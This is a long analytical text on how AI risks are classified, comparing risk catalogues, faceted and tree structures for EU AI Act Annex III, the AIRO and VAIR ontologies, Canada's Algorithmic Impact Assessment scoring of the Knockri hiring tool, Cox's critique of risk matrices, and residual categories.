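*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources using the MIT repository's seven areas. The sources were model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) from the sharing site Hugging Face, the MIT repository itself, which then held 967 risks, and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database. A language model sorted the model cards and the incidents, and it matched the researchers' own choices on 84% of a sample of 50 risks.

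Developers mostly wrote about what they can see while testing a model. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks they mentioned and technical failures 37%, against 27% and 24% of incidents. The other five areas differed more:

| Area of risk | Developers' model cards | MIT repository | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
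| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

A list drawn only from model cards would barely mention fraud, which is among the most common harms in the news, while one drawn only from news would barely mention slow harms such as growing inequality. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. This is convincing for developers, but less convincing for researchers when it comes to malicious use, where the difference between 17% and 22% is modest.

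The developers' figures are also less reliable than they look. Of 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, about 85% had no real content there, mostly because the developer had left the template's placeholder text in place. Many of the remaining sections were copies. The percentages include those copies, so a paragraph about bias is counted again each time someone pastes it into another card.

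The results depend on the categories as well as the sources. When Rao and colleagues sorted the same developers' risks with a version of Weidinger's taxonomy, which has no category for technical failures, the share under representation and toxicity rose from 44% to over 62% because it now included many of those failures.

Researchers also list different risks depending on their field. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and built a taxonomy of risks for each field. The ethics taxonomy has 6 broad and 60 narrow categories, and the safety taxonomy has 7 and 56. Almost only the ethics papers dealt with people who can't appeal against an automated decision, software that manages workers, and data collected without consent, while almost only the safety papers dealt with AI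 agents that collude and outsiders who tamper with the reward signals that agents learn from. A list built from safety papers alone would probably leave out people who can't appeal against an automated decision.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven kinds of risk that ethics and safety researchers both study, including unexplainable systems, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, though the two fields often approach the same risk differently. On governance, for example, ethics papers are mostly about who is accountable, and safety papers are mostly about whether the system is technically reliable. The size of the divide also depends on where they looked for papers. Their ethics papers all come from two conferences. Safety has no conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

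### Testing a list with free labels

One way to check a finished list is to describe the cases without it and see if the same categories come up. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) did this in October 2026 in *The AI Risk Observatory*. They had used a language model to find and sort mentions of AI in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. They had written the ten risk categories themselves, including cybersecurity, regulation and effects on the workforce.

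The sources also shaped the list. In 2025 the most common category, found in 27.4% of reports, was strategic and competitive risk, which includes the danger that a rival adopts AI first. This is a risk to shareholders, so a law that protects job applicants is unlikely to include it.

For the test, Jaworski and Sutton had the model label 100 passages about AI risk freely, without showing it the ten categories. It produced usable output for 96. A passage could receive several labels, and the model came up with 107 different ones. Many meant almost the same thing, such as one for exposure to AI fraud and another for the risk of fraud with generative AI. Merging the labels by hand produced eight themes. Six matched categories on the fixed list, and the other two, data governance and model ethics, fitted fairly well under regulation and reputation.

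No passage in the sample needed an eleventh category, which is good evidence that the list has no large gap for passages like these. The 107 labels also show why a fixed list is useful. If the model invented new names every year, nobody could tell whether fraud was rising or had just been renamed.

But four of the ten categories never appeared: operational and technical failures, information integrity (which covers deepfakes), environmental impact, and national security. Jaworski and Sutton accept that the test doesn't validate these four. Chance alone could explain why environmental impact and national security were missing, since each occurred in fewer than 2% of reports in 2024.

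The mismatch for operational and technical failures is harder to explain. Using the fixed list, the model found this category in about three-fifths of the 2023 and 2024 reports that mentioned any AI risk, but none of the eight themes from the free labels corresponded to it. Perhaps such labels were merged by hand into other themes. Or the fixed list may lead the model to find the category, since the model is instructed to prefer a weak label over none when a link is plausible but uncertain. In that case, some of the reported growth in technical risks would come from the list rather than from what companies reported.

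The test can't show whether other people would use the categories in the same way, because it had no second set of coders. It also didn't cover small companies, since all 100 passages came from 30 reports by 15 large ones. A risk that mainly worries small firms could be missing from both the list and the sample.

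## Is it better to sort uses in a tree or along several facets?

EU legislators arranged the risky uses in Annex III as a tree, with 25 entries under eight areas. Slattery's scheme for the causes of risk instead sorts each risk along three independent facets. Librarians have been comparing these two structures since the 1930s, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

### What each structure can express

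In a hierarchy, whatever holds for a class holds for everything below it. If mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, whales breathe air. Kwaśnik (1999), in *The Role of Classification in Knowledge Representation and Discovery*, counts this inheritance among the main strengths of hierarchies, and laws depend on it. A provider that knows its CV ranker is high-risk also knows that the ranker needs a conformity assessment, because every high-risk system does.

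Whoever builds a hierarchy needs to know the field well enough to lay out the classes in advance, and should divide each level by a single criterion. Kwaśnik notes that a hierarchy works badly when people have good reasons to group the same things in different ways.

S. R. Ranganathan, an Indian mathematician who became a librarian, published an alternative in 1933. His Colon Classification still starts with broad subjects such as medicine, but within a subject the librarian builds a class from five facets: personality (the main thing the book is about), matter (a material or property), energy (an action), space and time. For a book on the treatment of tuberculosis of the lungs in India in the 1950s, the librarian combines separate codes for lungs, tuberculosis, treatment, India and the decade, so the scheme doesn't need to list that combination in advance.

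According to *facet analysis*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), Ranganathan set out basic principles and applied them rigorously, as a mathematician would. The Classification Research Group, a circle of British librarians, developed the method further. One member, B. C. Vickery, described the aim as "homogeneous, mutually exclusive facets", each based on one characteristic. The group's work led to the second edition of the Bliss Classification, which replaces Ranganathan's five categories with thirteen. They include the agent, who carries out an action, and the "patient", the person or thing acted on. Rules for AI need much the same pair, because they deal with both the employer who runs a ranking system and the applicants it ranks.

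Facets have drawbacks too. Kwaśnik points out that the right ones are hard to choose, that a bare set of facets doesn't show how its values relate to each other, and that people find the result hard to picture. Ranganathan also had to decide which facet comes first, because books on a shelf stand in a single line. If the code for lungs precedes the code for India, the books on lungs stand together and the books on Indian medicine are scattered. A database can sort by any facet on request, which makes facets more practical for a register of AI systems than they were for a library.

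### Why a tree of AI uses breaks

A use of AI has a sector, a function, a deployer and someone it affects, and a tree has to divide by one of these first. For example, border officers might use software to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. A tree that divides first by sector puts this software under migration and a police lie detector under law enforcement. Annex III does this, at points 7(a) and 6(b), so an official who wanted to change the rule on lie detectors would have to amend two entries. Dividing first by function would put the lie detectors together, but would scatter border officers' other uses of AI across many branches.

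Librarians call related things that a tree puts in separate branches "distributed relatives". In *Changing Perspectives on Classification as a Knowledge-Representation Process*, Kwaśnik (2019) returned to the 1999 article and also asked how classifications may mask or distort knowledge. Distributed relatives are a good example. In a register that follows Annex III, police systems are easy to count, but counting systems that read emotions means searching several branches.

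Annex III doesn't divide uses consistently by sector. Seven of its areas are sectors or public functions, but the first is biometrics, a technology that shops, employers and police forces can all use. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page includes under that heading both surveillance systems and software that searches a media archive for the faces or voices of public figures.

One technology can fall into several categories. Emotion recognition is high-risk under the biometrics heading, but using it on employees or pupils is mostly banned. If police use it as a lie detector, it also falls under the law enforcement entry.

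Two careful readers can also classify the same system differently if they start in different branches. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's Real-Time ID Check, which used face recognition to confirm that the person driving was the registered driver. Drivers who failed twice in a row could lose their contract and their licences, and the reported failures particularly affected drivers from ethnic minorities. The biometrics entry excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a reader who starts there may conclude that the check isn't high-risk. A reader who starts with employment will find point 4(b), on decisions that affect the terms of work, which is where Golpayegani and colleagues place the system.

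The Commission's four risk levels have a similar flaw. They place the Article 50 transparency duties between high and minimal risk, although a high-risk system can have those duties too. Treating the duties as a separate facet is clearer. Each use is then sorted by two yes-or-no questions, whether it is high-risk and whether Article 50 applies, and all four combinations occur. Emotion recognition in a shop is high-risk and has Article 50 duties. The CV ranker is high-risk but probably has no Article 50 duties, a shop's customer-service chatbot has only the Article 50 duties, and a spam filter is neither high-risk nor subject to Article 50.

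The two routes into the high-risk tier can also overlap, and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) draws them as a Venn diagram.

### Annex III in five parts

Delaram Golpayegani, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, rewrote the whole of Annex III as facets. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, presented a version based on a draft of the law, and Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, updated it to the final text. Golpayegani went through the 25 entries by hand, marked the features that seemed to make each one high-risk, and grouped them until the smallest set remained that could still tell the entries apart. Five questions were left:

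- In which domain does someone use the system?
- For what purpose?
- What capability, such as face recognition, does the system use to achieve it?
- Who is the deployer?
- Who is the subject, meaning the person the system is used on?

Three entries look like this, with the wording shortened:

| Facet | 4(a), recruitment | 5(a), public benefits | 6(a), victims of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Employment | Public services | Law enforcement |
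| Purpose | Any of eight, including screening applications and evaluating candidates | Any of ten, including judging eligibility for assistance and withdrawing it | Assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim |
| Capability | Any | Any | Any |
| Deployer | Any | A public authority or its agent | A law enforcement authority, its agent or an EU body |
| Subject | Applicants and potential applicants | Applicants, recipients and families | Any person |

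A use matches an entry if the entry allows the use's value for every facet. In symbols, a use is a list of five values (d, p, c, o, s), and an entry is a list of five sets (D, P, C, O, S). The use matches the entry when d is in D, p is in P, and so on for all five. "Any" means that the set contains every possible value, so that facet doesn't affect the match.

Golpayegani split three of the 25 entries in two, which produced 28 patterns. Point 4(b), for example, covers any software that decides on promotions or dismissals, but it covers task-allocation software only if that software works by analysing workers' behaviour or traits.

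Capability matters in only seven of the 28 patterns, mainly those on biometrics, lie detection and profiling. The deployer matters in 15, including every pattern for policing and migration. Nearly all 28 name both a domain and a purpose, and a tree can handle that pair fairly well. The legislators' tree is therefore a reasonable fit for areas such as education and insurance, and facets are useful mostly in the few areas where the same technology appears under several headings.

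VioGén, a Spanish police system, is one case that needs facets. It estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be assaulted again by the same person, and officers use the result to decide on police protection. Golpayegani and colleagues find that VioGén fits point 6(a), because it assesses a victim's risk, and may also fit point 5(a), if police protection counts as essential public assistance. A faceted record can list both purposes, but a tree would give VioGén only one place.

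A faceted description can also outlast changes in the law's numbering. The 2023 presentation described a system that police use to assess suspects' past criminal behaviour, and placed it under point 6(e) of the draft. In the final Act, the same purpose appears under 6(d), and 6(e) now covers a different group of systems that profile people. Only the rule that links the description to an entry would need to change.

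Vickery's demand for mutually exclusive facets is harder to meet. Golpayegani found two equally good ways to describe a lie detector. Lie detection can be its capability, with any purpose, or its purpose, with emotion recognition as the capability. The biometric entries have the same problem, since one has "categorisation" as its purpose and "biometric categorisation" as its capability. Two people filling in the same form could therefore put the same fact in different boxes, and a search of one box would miss some of the systems.

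The rewriting can also broaden the law by accident. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. Golpayegani's pattern covers remote identification *or* biometric identification. Read literally, it would include a staff clock that identifies workers by having them press a finger on it and searching a database for the fingerprint.

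These five questions were designed for Annex III, and they turned out not to work for the Act's bans. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act*, tried them on the eight original bans in Article 5. Who deployed the system never decided the matter, while three other things sometimes did:

- **The data.** One ban covers building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.
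- **The place.** The ban on emotion recognition applies in workplaces and schools.
- **The harm.** Three bans depend on what the system does to people, which someone can establish only by assessing the risk.

Facets that suit one set of duties may therefore miss what matters for the next, which supports Kwaśnik's warning that facets are hard to choose.

### AIRO and VAIR

A row of facet values doesn't show how the values are connected. If a record lists two affected people and one risk, it doesn't show which person faces the risk. An ontology can record this because it formally describes kinds of things and the relations between them, in a form that software can process.

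Golpayegani and colleagues built two ontologies around the AI Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines the structure, with 56 classes and 61 types of relation. One part describes the use of a system, the other describes risks, and the "hasRisk" relation connects them. A risk has a consequence, the consequence has an impact, and the impact has a severity and falls on someone. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) supplies the values, with 402 classes taken mainly from the Act and from international standards. The researchers started with a single ontology but split it because the main concepts stayed stable while each new draft of the law brought new purposes.

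Proctify, an invented example, is software that watches students through a webcam during online exams. Its record gives education as the domain, detecting prohibited behaviour during tests as the purpose, face recognition as the capability, a university as the deployer, and both students and other people in the room as subjects. The entry for exam monitoring in Annex III mentions only students, which makes it easy to overlook a flatmate who walks past the camera. The record also links the system to a risk, lower accuracy on darker skin, and to a control, testing for bias.

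Facets describe many classes with few terms. Four facets with five values each use 20 terms to describe 625 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). A tree that listed them all would need 625 end points. Adding one value to one facet adds 125 combinations.

VAIR has 11 domains, 118 purposes, 32 capabilities, 17 kinds of operator (which include deployers) and 17 kinds of subject. If each use takes one value per facet, these 195 terms give 11 × 118 × 32 × 17 × 17 = 12,003,904 combinations. There are far fewer real uses, because most combinations make no sense, such as a fire brigade marking exams for visa applicants, and some values overlap, since a student is also a natural person. One pattern can cover many combinations, so nobody has to write them all out. The pattern for recruitment, with its eight purposes and four kinds of subject, covers 8 × 32 × 17 × 4 = 17,408.

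There is less evidence that AIRO and VAIR work than that people like them. Golpayegani and colleagues tested them on Proctify, the Uber system and VioGén, and chose all three partly because they were highly likely to be high-risk. The tests show that the vocabulary can describe such systems, but not that the rules correctly exclude harmless ones, because none of the three was harmless. The researchers acknowledge that they used a limited set of examples, and point to uptake as further evidence. Research groups at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs have used the work, and Nokia's researchers checked the five-part description with AI practitioners and compliance experts. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, has added the concepts to its Data Privacy Vocabulary. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Golpayegani, 2026) sets out the resulting terms.

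### The OECD's and NIST's schemes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a framework for classifying AI systems in 2022. Golpayegani and colleagues list its five dimensions as people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. Each dimension contains smaller questions. For example, "economic context" includes the industry and business function, and "people and planet" includes whether those affected can opt out.

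An OECD-style record of the CV ranker would therefore include details that Annex III leaves out, such as where the training data came from and how the model learned. These don't affect the ranker's tier in the EU, but they would help an inspector decide which of 50 high-risk rankers to examine first. The form would also be longer, with more answers to get wrong. CSET has run an experiment on how consistently people classify systems with this type of framework.

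The 2024 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is narrower. It covers a single facet, the human activity that AI supports, and divides it into 16 kinds, such as decision-making, detection, monitoring and content creation. One use can involve several activities. The taxonomy deliberately leaves out the sector and the technique, which makes it easy to compare how well AI helps with the same activity in a hospital and in a bank. It can't sort uses by risk on its own, though, because a system that recommends films and one that recommends job candidates could both count as "recommendation". It would work better as one facet of a larger scheme, where a second facet for the sector would separate the two.

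Both schemes were published as ways to describe and compare systems. Neither sets out duties, so a government that wanted to use either in a law would have to write them itself.

### From a description to a duty

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis show what such a rule looks like when a computer applies it. Their example is a chatbot that impersonates someone's friend to obtain money. The relevant ban covers deceptive techniques that impair people's decisions and cause significant harm. The researchers turn this into an if-then rule, which checks in order whether:

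1. the system's capability is a deceptive technique;
2. its subject is a person;
3. it carries a risk whose consequence is impaired decision-making;
4. that consequence leads to harm of extremely high severity, and the harm falls on a person.

If all of this is true, the software labels the system as prohibited. Anyone can inspect the rule, and those who dispute the result can see which condition produced it. This is an advantage over a lawyer's memo that gives only a probable answer.

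But the Act refers to "significant harm", while the rule requires a severity of "extremely high". If two people record the same chatbot and one rates the victim's loss as only "high", the rule doesn't apply to that record and the chatbot passes. Somebody still has to interpret the law's vague phrase when choosing the severity value. The researchers warn that the harm conditions need legal interpretation and that their framework does not replace legal advice. *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, an online checklist from their institute, the ADAPT Centre, carries a similar disclaimer.

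Gasiola and colleagues observe that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment to the provider or deployer. Rearranging the criteria can't change that, but facets can show where reviewers disagree. If two reviewers agree on a system's domain, capability, deployer and subject, they can limit their discussion to its purpose.

The copier from the hiring example shows the limits of the five questions. Like the ranker, it is used in employment and its subjects are job applicants. One of the purposes listed for recruitment is "job application analysis", which could reasonably describe copying dates and qualifications. The copier would then match the same pattern as the ranker. The Commission's draft guidelines separate the two by how their output affects the decision, which none of the five questions covers.

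A sixth facet could fill the gap, with values such as "copies", "organises", "scores" and "decides". It would also help with Colorado's law and the American memorandum, which depend on the same distinction. But people would then disagree about which value applies. For example, a table that lists the longest-serving candidates first would be as hard to place here as it is under Colorado's law.

A law also has to specify what happens when a use matches two rules. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis suggest checking the bans first and the high-risk entries afterwards, though they haven't yet combined the two sets of rules. The European Commission likewise asks providers a fixed series of questions, first about the system's intended purpose, then about the product route, then about Annex III. These questions also form a tree, but the answer to more than one of them can be yes for the same system. A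 regulator would probably do best to record uses by facet and decide on duties in a fixed order.

Which category comes first can matter even inside one tier. VioGén may meet two entries in Annex III, and both make it high-risk. But in the EU database, entries for public benefits are public and those for law enforcement are not. The faceted record lists both purposes, but someone still has to decide whether a victim in Spain can look the system up.

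## Can a risk score replace a list?

Annex III covers only the uses it names. The alternative is to score each use by how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then divide the scores into levels. Scoring can cover uses that nobody has seen before. Canada's federal directive sorts systems by questionnaire, and departments have to publish their answers, so readers can see how this works.

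### Canada's questionnaire

The questionnaire, known as the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, has 65 questions about risk. Each answer carries a fixed number of points, and the points add up to a "raw impact score". Another 41 questions about safeguards produce a separate mitigation score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximums as of May 2026:

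| Question group | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, currently 62 of 77, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. With 61 points, it takes off nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, sets the level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV (very high impact).

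A department fills in the form when it starts to design a system and again before launch. If it doesn't know the answer to a question, the guide tells it to pick the option with the lowest score. A department that never looked into a problem therefore gets the same points as one that looked and found nothing.

### A hiring tool that scored 28

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs the questionnaire, also had to fill it in for its own planned trial of a hiring tool. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* released the result on 28 February 2024. The tool, Knockri, transcribes candidates' recorded answers to interview questions and scores each answer by how many behaviours on a checklist it mentions. The department planned to try it on about 350 candidates. An HR adviser would review all of them, and anyone could ask for an in-person assessment instead.

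The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list the points for each answer, which come to 33:

- Data added 16. A third party had collected the training data (4) and the interview recordings (4), the system connected to other IT systems (4), and smaller items made up the rest.
- Impact added 13. Outsiders had developed the system (4), it would assist an officer (2), and its effects would be reversible (1) and brief (1). The other five points were the minimum for "little to no impact" on five things, including rights and economic interests.
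- The algorithm was a trade secret, which added 3.
- The decision concerned employment, which added 1.

In the EU, evaluating job candidates is almost enough on its own to determine a tool's risk tier, but in this score it counted for a quarter as much as a connection to another IT system.

An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximums for this version of the form as 126 raw points and 46 mitigation points. Knockri's 33 raw points were 26% of the maximum, just inside Level II. But it got 37 of the 46 mitigation points, or 80.4%, so the deduction applied and its score fell to 28, which is Level I. With one fewer mitigation point, it would have stayed at Level II.

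At Level I, the department did not have to get peer review, notify candidates or seek special approval. For higher-rated systems, the Government of Canada requires steps such as having an outside expert review the system or publishing its specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

One answer on the form, that Knockri does not use personal information as input, looks wrong, because the input is recordings of candidates talking about their work. The department's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* says that Knockri "collects and stores sensitive personal information" and lists nine privacy risks. On the same version of the form, a "yes" adds four points, plus two if the information is used in a decision about the person it describes. That would have made the raw score 39 and the reduced score 33, which is Level II.

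The "no" doesn't consistently produce Level I either. The department claimed three safeguard points for protecting personal information, including one for removing identifying details, but its explanation only describes when it will delete the data. This may well have been a mistake, but without those three points it would have lost the deduction and stayed at Level II.

### Why a cut-off attracts scores just below it

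If a score has a cut-off, two AI uses that differ by one point can face different duties. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from car manufacturing, where moving a borderline hazard from the top safety class to the next one down can halve the development effort.

Canadian officials can also see how close their score is to a threshold. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) points out that the website updates the score as they answer, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page invites them to use the tool "as many times as you need". They can get under a threshold without lying, because some questions ask for an opinion, such as whether the people affected are "particularly vulnerable". An official who is unsure has a reason to choose the answer that gives a lower score.

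Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a model that sorts a backlog of unemployment benefit recalculations. The model scored 30, and Level I then ended at 31. The department answered that its claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the model would have little or no effect on their economic interests. In the worst case it described, someone entitled to a higher benefit is marked as needing no change.

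Two scores near a line say nothing about motive. Better evidence would be a pile-up just under 25% across all the published assessments.

Lists also have borderline cases, as the Commission's examples of CV software show. But a dispute about a list is usually over a few words, rather than any of the 65 answers behind a score.

### Cox's conditions for a risk matrix

Canada's form adds up points without accounting for how probable a harm is. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, considers it incomplete for that reason. Many other organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. The colours should follow probability multiplied by severity.

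Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out when they can. He set three conditions:

1. **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
2. **Betweenness.** A small rise in probability and severity can't move a risk from green to red without passing through another colour.
3. **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size get the same colour.

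The third condition can't hold everywhere. On a graph of probability against severity, equal risks lie along a falling curve, because a milder harm must be more probable to pose the same risk. The cells have straight sides, so the curves cut across them. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green cells and allows inconsistencies in yellow ones.

Together the conditions leave very little choice. The left column and the bottom row must be green, and nothing in the second column or second row can be red. A three-by-three matrix in three colours has only one permissible pattern:

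| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Green |

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the argument. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, a curve of equal risk passes through the middle of that edge. The curve slopes down, so part of the green cell lies above it and part of the red cell lies below it. Some green risks are therefore larger than some red ones, which breaks the first condition, so red and green cells can't share an edge. Red can't appear in the left column or bottom row either, because the curve for a small enough risk runs through every cell there, including the green one in the corner.

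With equal steps on both axes, this pattern rates the worst possible harm green as long as its probability is below one third. Few people would accept that if the harm were a wrongful prison sentence. Practitioners often don't follow the pattern. A review in the Journal of Petroleum Technology found that most of the papers it examined had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

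### How a matrix gets the order wrong

Suppose a benefits office rates two AI tools by the probability and severity of the harm they might cause, where a severity of 1 means a claimant loses a year's payments. It splits both scales into low and high at 0.5. The first tool has a 0.49 probability of causing a loss of 0.49, about six months' payments. Both values are below 0.5, so the tool gets the lowest rating. The second has a 0.51 probability of causing a loss of 0.10, about five weeks' payments. It gets a higher rating because its probability is above 0.5.

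| | Probability | Severity | Product | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 12.5 weeks | Low |
| Second tool | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.7 weeks | Medium |

The office would look first at the tool that does about a fifth as much damage.

This kind of error becomes systematic when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Suppose probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. Probability times severity is then at least 0.125 for any risk in the low cell and less than that for any risk in a medium cell. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low and medium risks backwards, which is worse than guessing at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. He found that even without this pattern, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs, partly because so many risks share a rating.

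*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's criticism of risk matrices on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The more severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81). The green category held risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right broad order. An error appeared only when the paper added four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. It concluded that Cox was right in theory, that the practical damage was limited, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. That seems fair for a hospital's first look at its hazards, but it's less reassuring for a law, where the rating itself sets the duties.

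### Why harm to rights has no common unit

A regulator who wanted to score AI uses under the AI Act would have to put numbers on the Act's definition of risk. Gasiola and colleagues find that each word of that definition involves an implicit choice.

Probability depends on what counts as the event. If a CV ranker wrongly places one application in 10,000 near the bottom, the probability of harm is 0.01% per application. For a vendor that handles 20,000 applications a year, the probability of at least one such mistake in a year is about 86%. Estimating probabilities only from past cases also puts any unrecorded harm at zero, which rewards providers for keeping few records. Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking for estimates under several interpretations.

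Severity is harder to score because the harms have no shared unit. Money is a suitable measure of property and business losses, but not of harm to freedom of expression or the rule of law. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment said that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes award a sum, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensates one person for one breach, and it doesn't show how many such transfers are as bad as one unfair trial. The same breach can also be a nuisance for most people but a danger to someone hiding from a violent partner.

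Ranking harms is easier than pricing them, and courts do it whenever they decide that one right outweighs another. But ranks can't be meaningfully added or multiplied. Krisper points out that if "high" is 3 and "moderate" is 2, their product of 6 has no meaning. The same objection applies to Canada's points, which include four points for a link to another IT system and one point for little or no effect on rights in the same total.

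The severity-first reading that Gasiola and colleagues favour considers more than the product of probability and severity. With some exceptions, the Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, even if the system rarely makes mistakes. For most Annex III uses, a low probability of harm can be taken into account later, through the exit rule.

A use with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.95 has a product of about 0.01, well below either tool in the benefits office, but a regulator who considers severity first would examine it before both of them. Putting severity first requires only a ranking of harms and a threshold above which they count as severe. Annex III can be read as such a threshold, which legislators set in advance for whole groups of uses.

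### Where scoring has the advantage

Defenders of scoring can reply that a list contains just as many debatable judgements and hides them. Nobody can look up how much weight the EU's negotiators gave to bias when they agreed on the wording about hiring. The Government of Canada publishes its tool's code, which shows the points for every answer. Outsiders can recalculate Knockri's level only because the form and the scoring are public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand the systems that affect his clients.

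This reply works better for the answers than for the weights. Mantelero found no explanation of why some of the Canadian questions carry more points than others, and criticised the form for putting equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy into a single question. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, similarly criticises a US Army matrix that weights severity at 0.6 and probability at 0.4 without saying why. Wall argues that such numbers reflect how much somebody minds each outcome, so they mean little unless the person responsible for the decision chose them. The answers may also get little explanation. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation.

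A government can also revise a score item by item without reopening a whole law. Canada has gone from 51 risk questions to 65, and the group about the system itself, which used to carry no points, can now add 17. But the levels are percentages of the maximum score, so new questions move the cut-offs for every system. Level I used to end at 31 points and now ends at 42. Knockri's 33 raw points would be Level I today even without a deduction, unless the new questions added about ten more. Whoever revises an item therefore has to rescore the old systems to see which have changed level.

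The advantage also depends on whether the assessment is published. When a private provider uses the AI Act's exit rule, the public sees only a short database entry, so outsiders would have little chance of finding a mistake in the provider's assessment like the one in the Knockri form.

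## What happens to uses that no category describes, and to systems with no fixed use?

Canada's scoring form gives a level to any system that somebody fills it in for, whereas a list such as Annex III leaves unlisted uses in a residual category. A general-purpose chatbot that can write poems, summarise contracts and rank job applicants fits several categories at once, and none of them describes it well.

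### What gets lost in "other"

Star and Bowker (2007), in *Enacting silence*, call whatever a classification system can't formally represent "residual", and argue that silences form around people in that position. They had already written more broadly in their 1999 book that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", in a passage reproduced in Dialogic's blog post *Geoffrey C. Bowker and Susan Leigh Star* (2010). They thought this was unavoidable and not always bad, but they called it an ethical choice, and therefore dangerous.

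*Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes the information lost when survey offices sort leftover answers under labels such as "don't know", "refused to answer", "none of the above" and "incoherent". An "incoherent" answer may come from a person with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of a minority language, or someone who is sick of surveys. Once the three share a label, nobody can separate them using only the totals.

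People put up with this because a leftover category lets them get on with their main job. Star compares the category to a kitchen junk drawer, which people use constantly but rarely study.

A new category can also leave new cases unclassified. In the late 1970s, Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer that doctors knew mainly from elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent, began to appear in younger men in San Francisco. Many of them were gay, and one early name for their condition, now known as AIDS, was "gay-related immune deficiency". That name didn't fit people infected through blood transfusions or health workers with the condition, and according to Star, their cases stayed unexplained for several years.

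When Star wrote, the official list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" categories for occupations that too few people held. Star notes that this rule puts "Prime Minister" in one of them. A similar rule for diseases would hide a single case of bubonic plague in a leftover category. The number of cases is therefore a poor basis for deciding what gets its own category, because some rare things matter a great deal.

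### Garbage codes: one Swedish death in four

Death statistics show how large a leftover category can get. A doctor who certifies a death has to identify the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events, and officials or software assign it a code from the International Classification of Diseases. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease project, which compares causes of death worldwide, call a code a "garbage code" if it can't be an underlying cause. Some garbage codes name conditions that can't cause death, such as low back pain. Others name a late stage, such as cardiac arrest, and leave out what led to it. The rest are leftover categories, such as "other ill-defined and unspecified causes".

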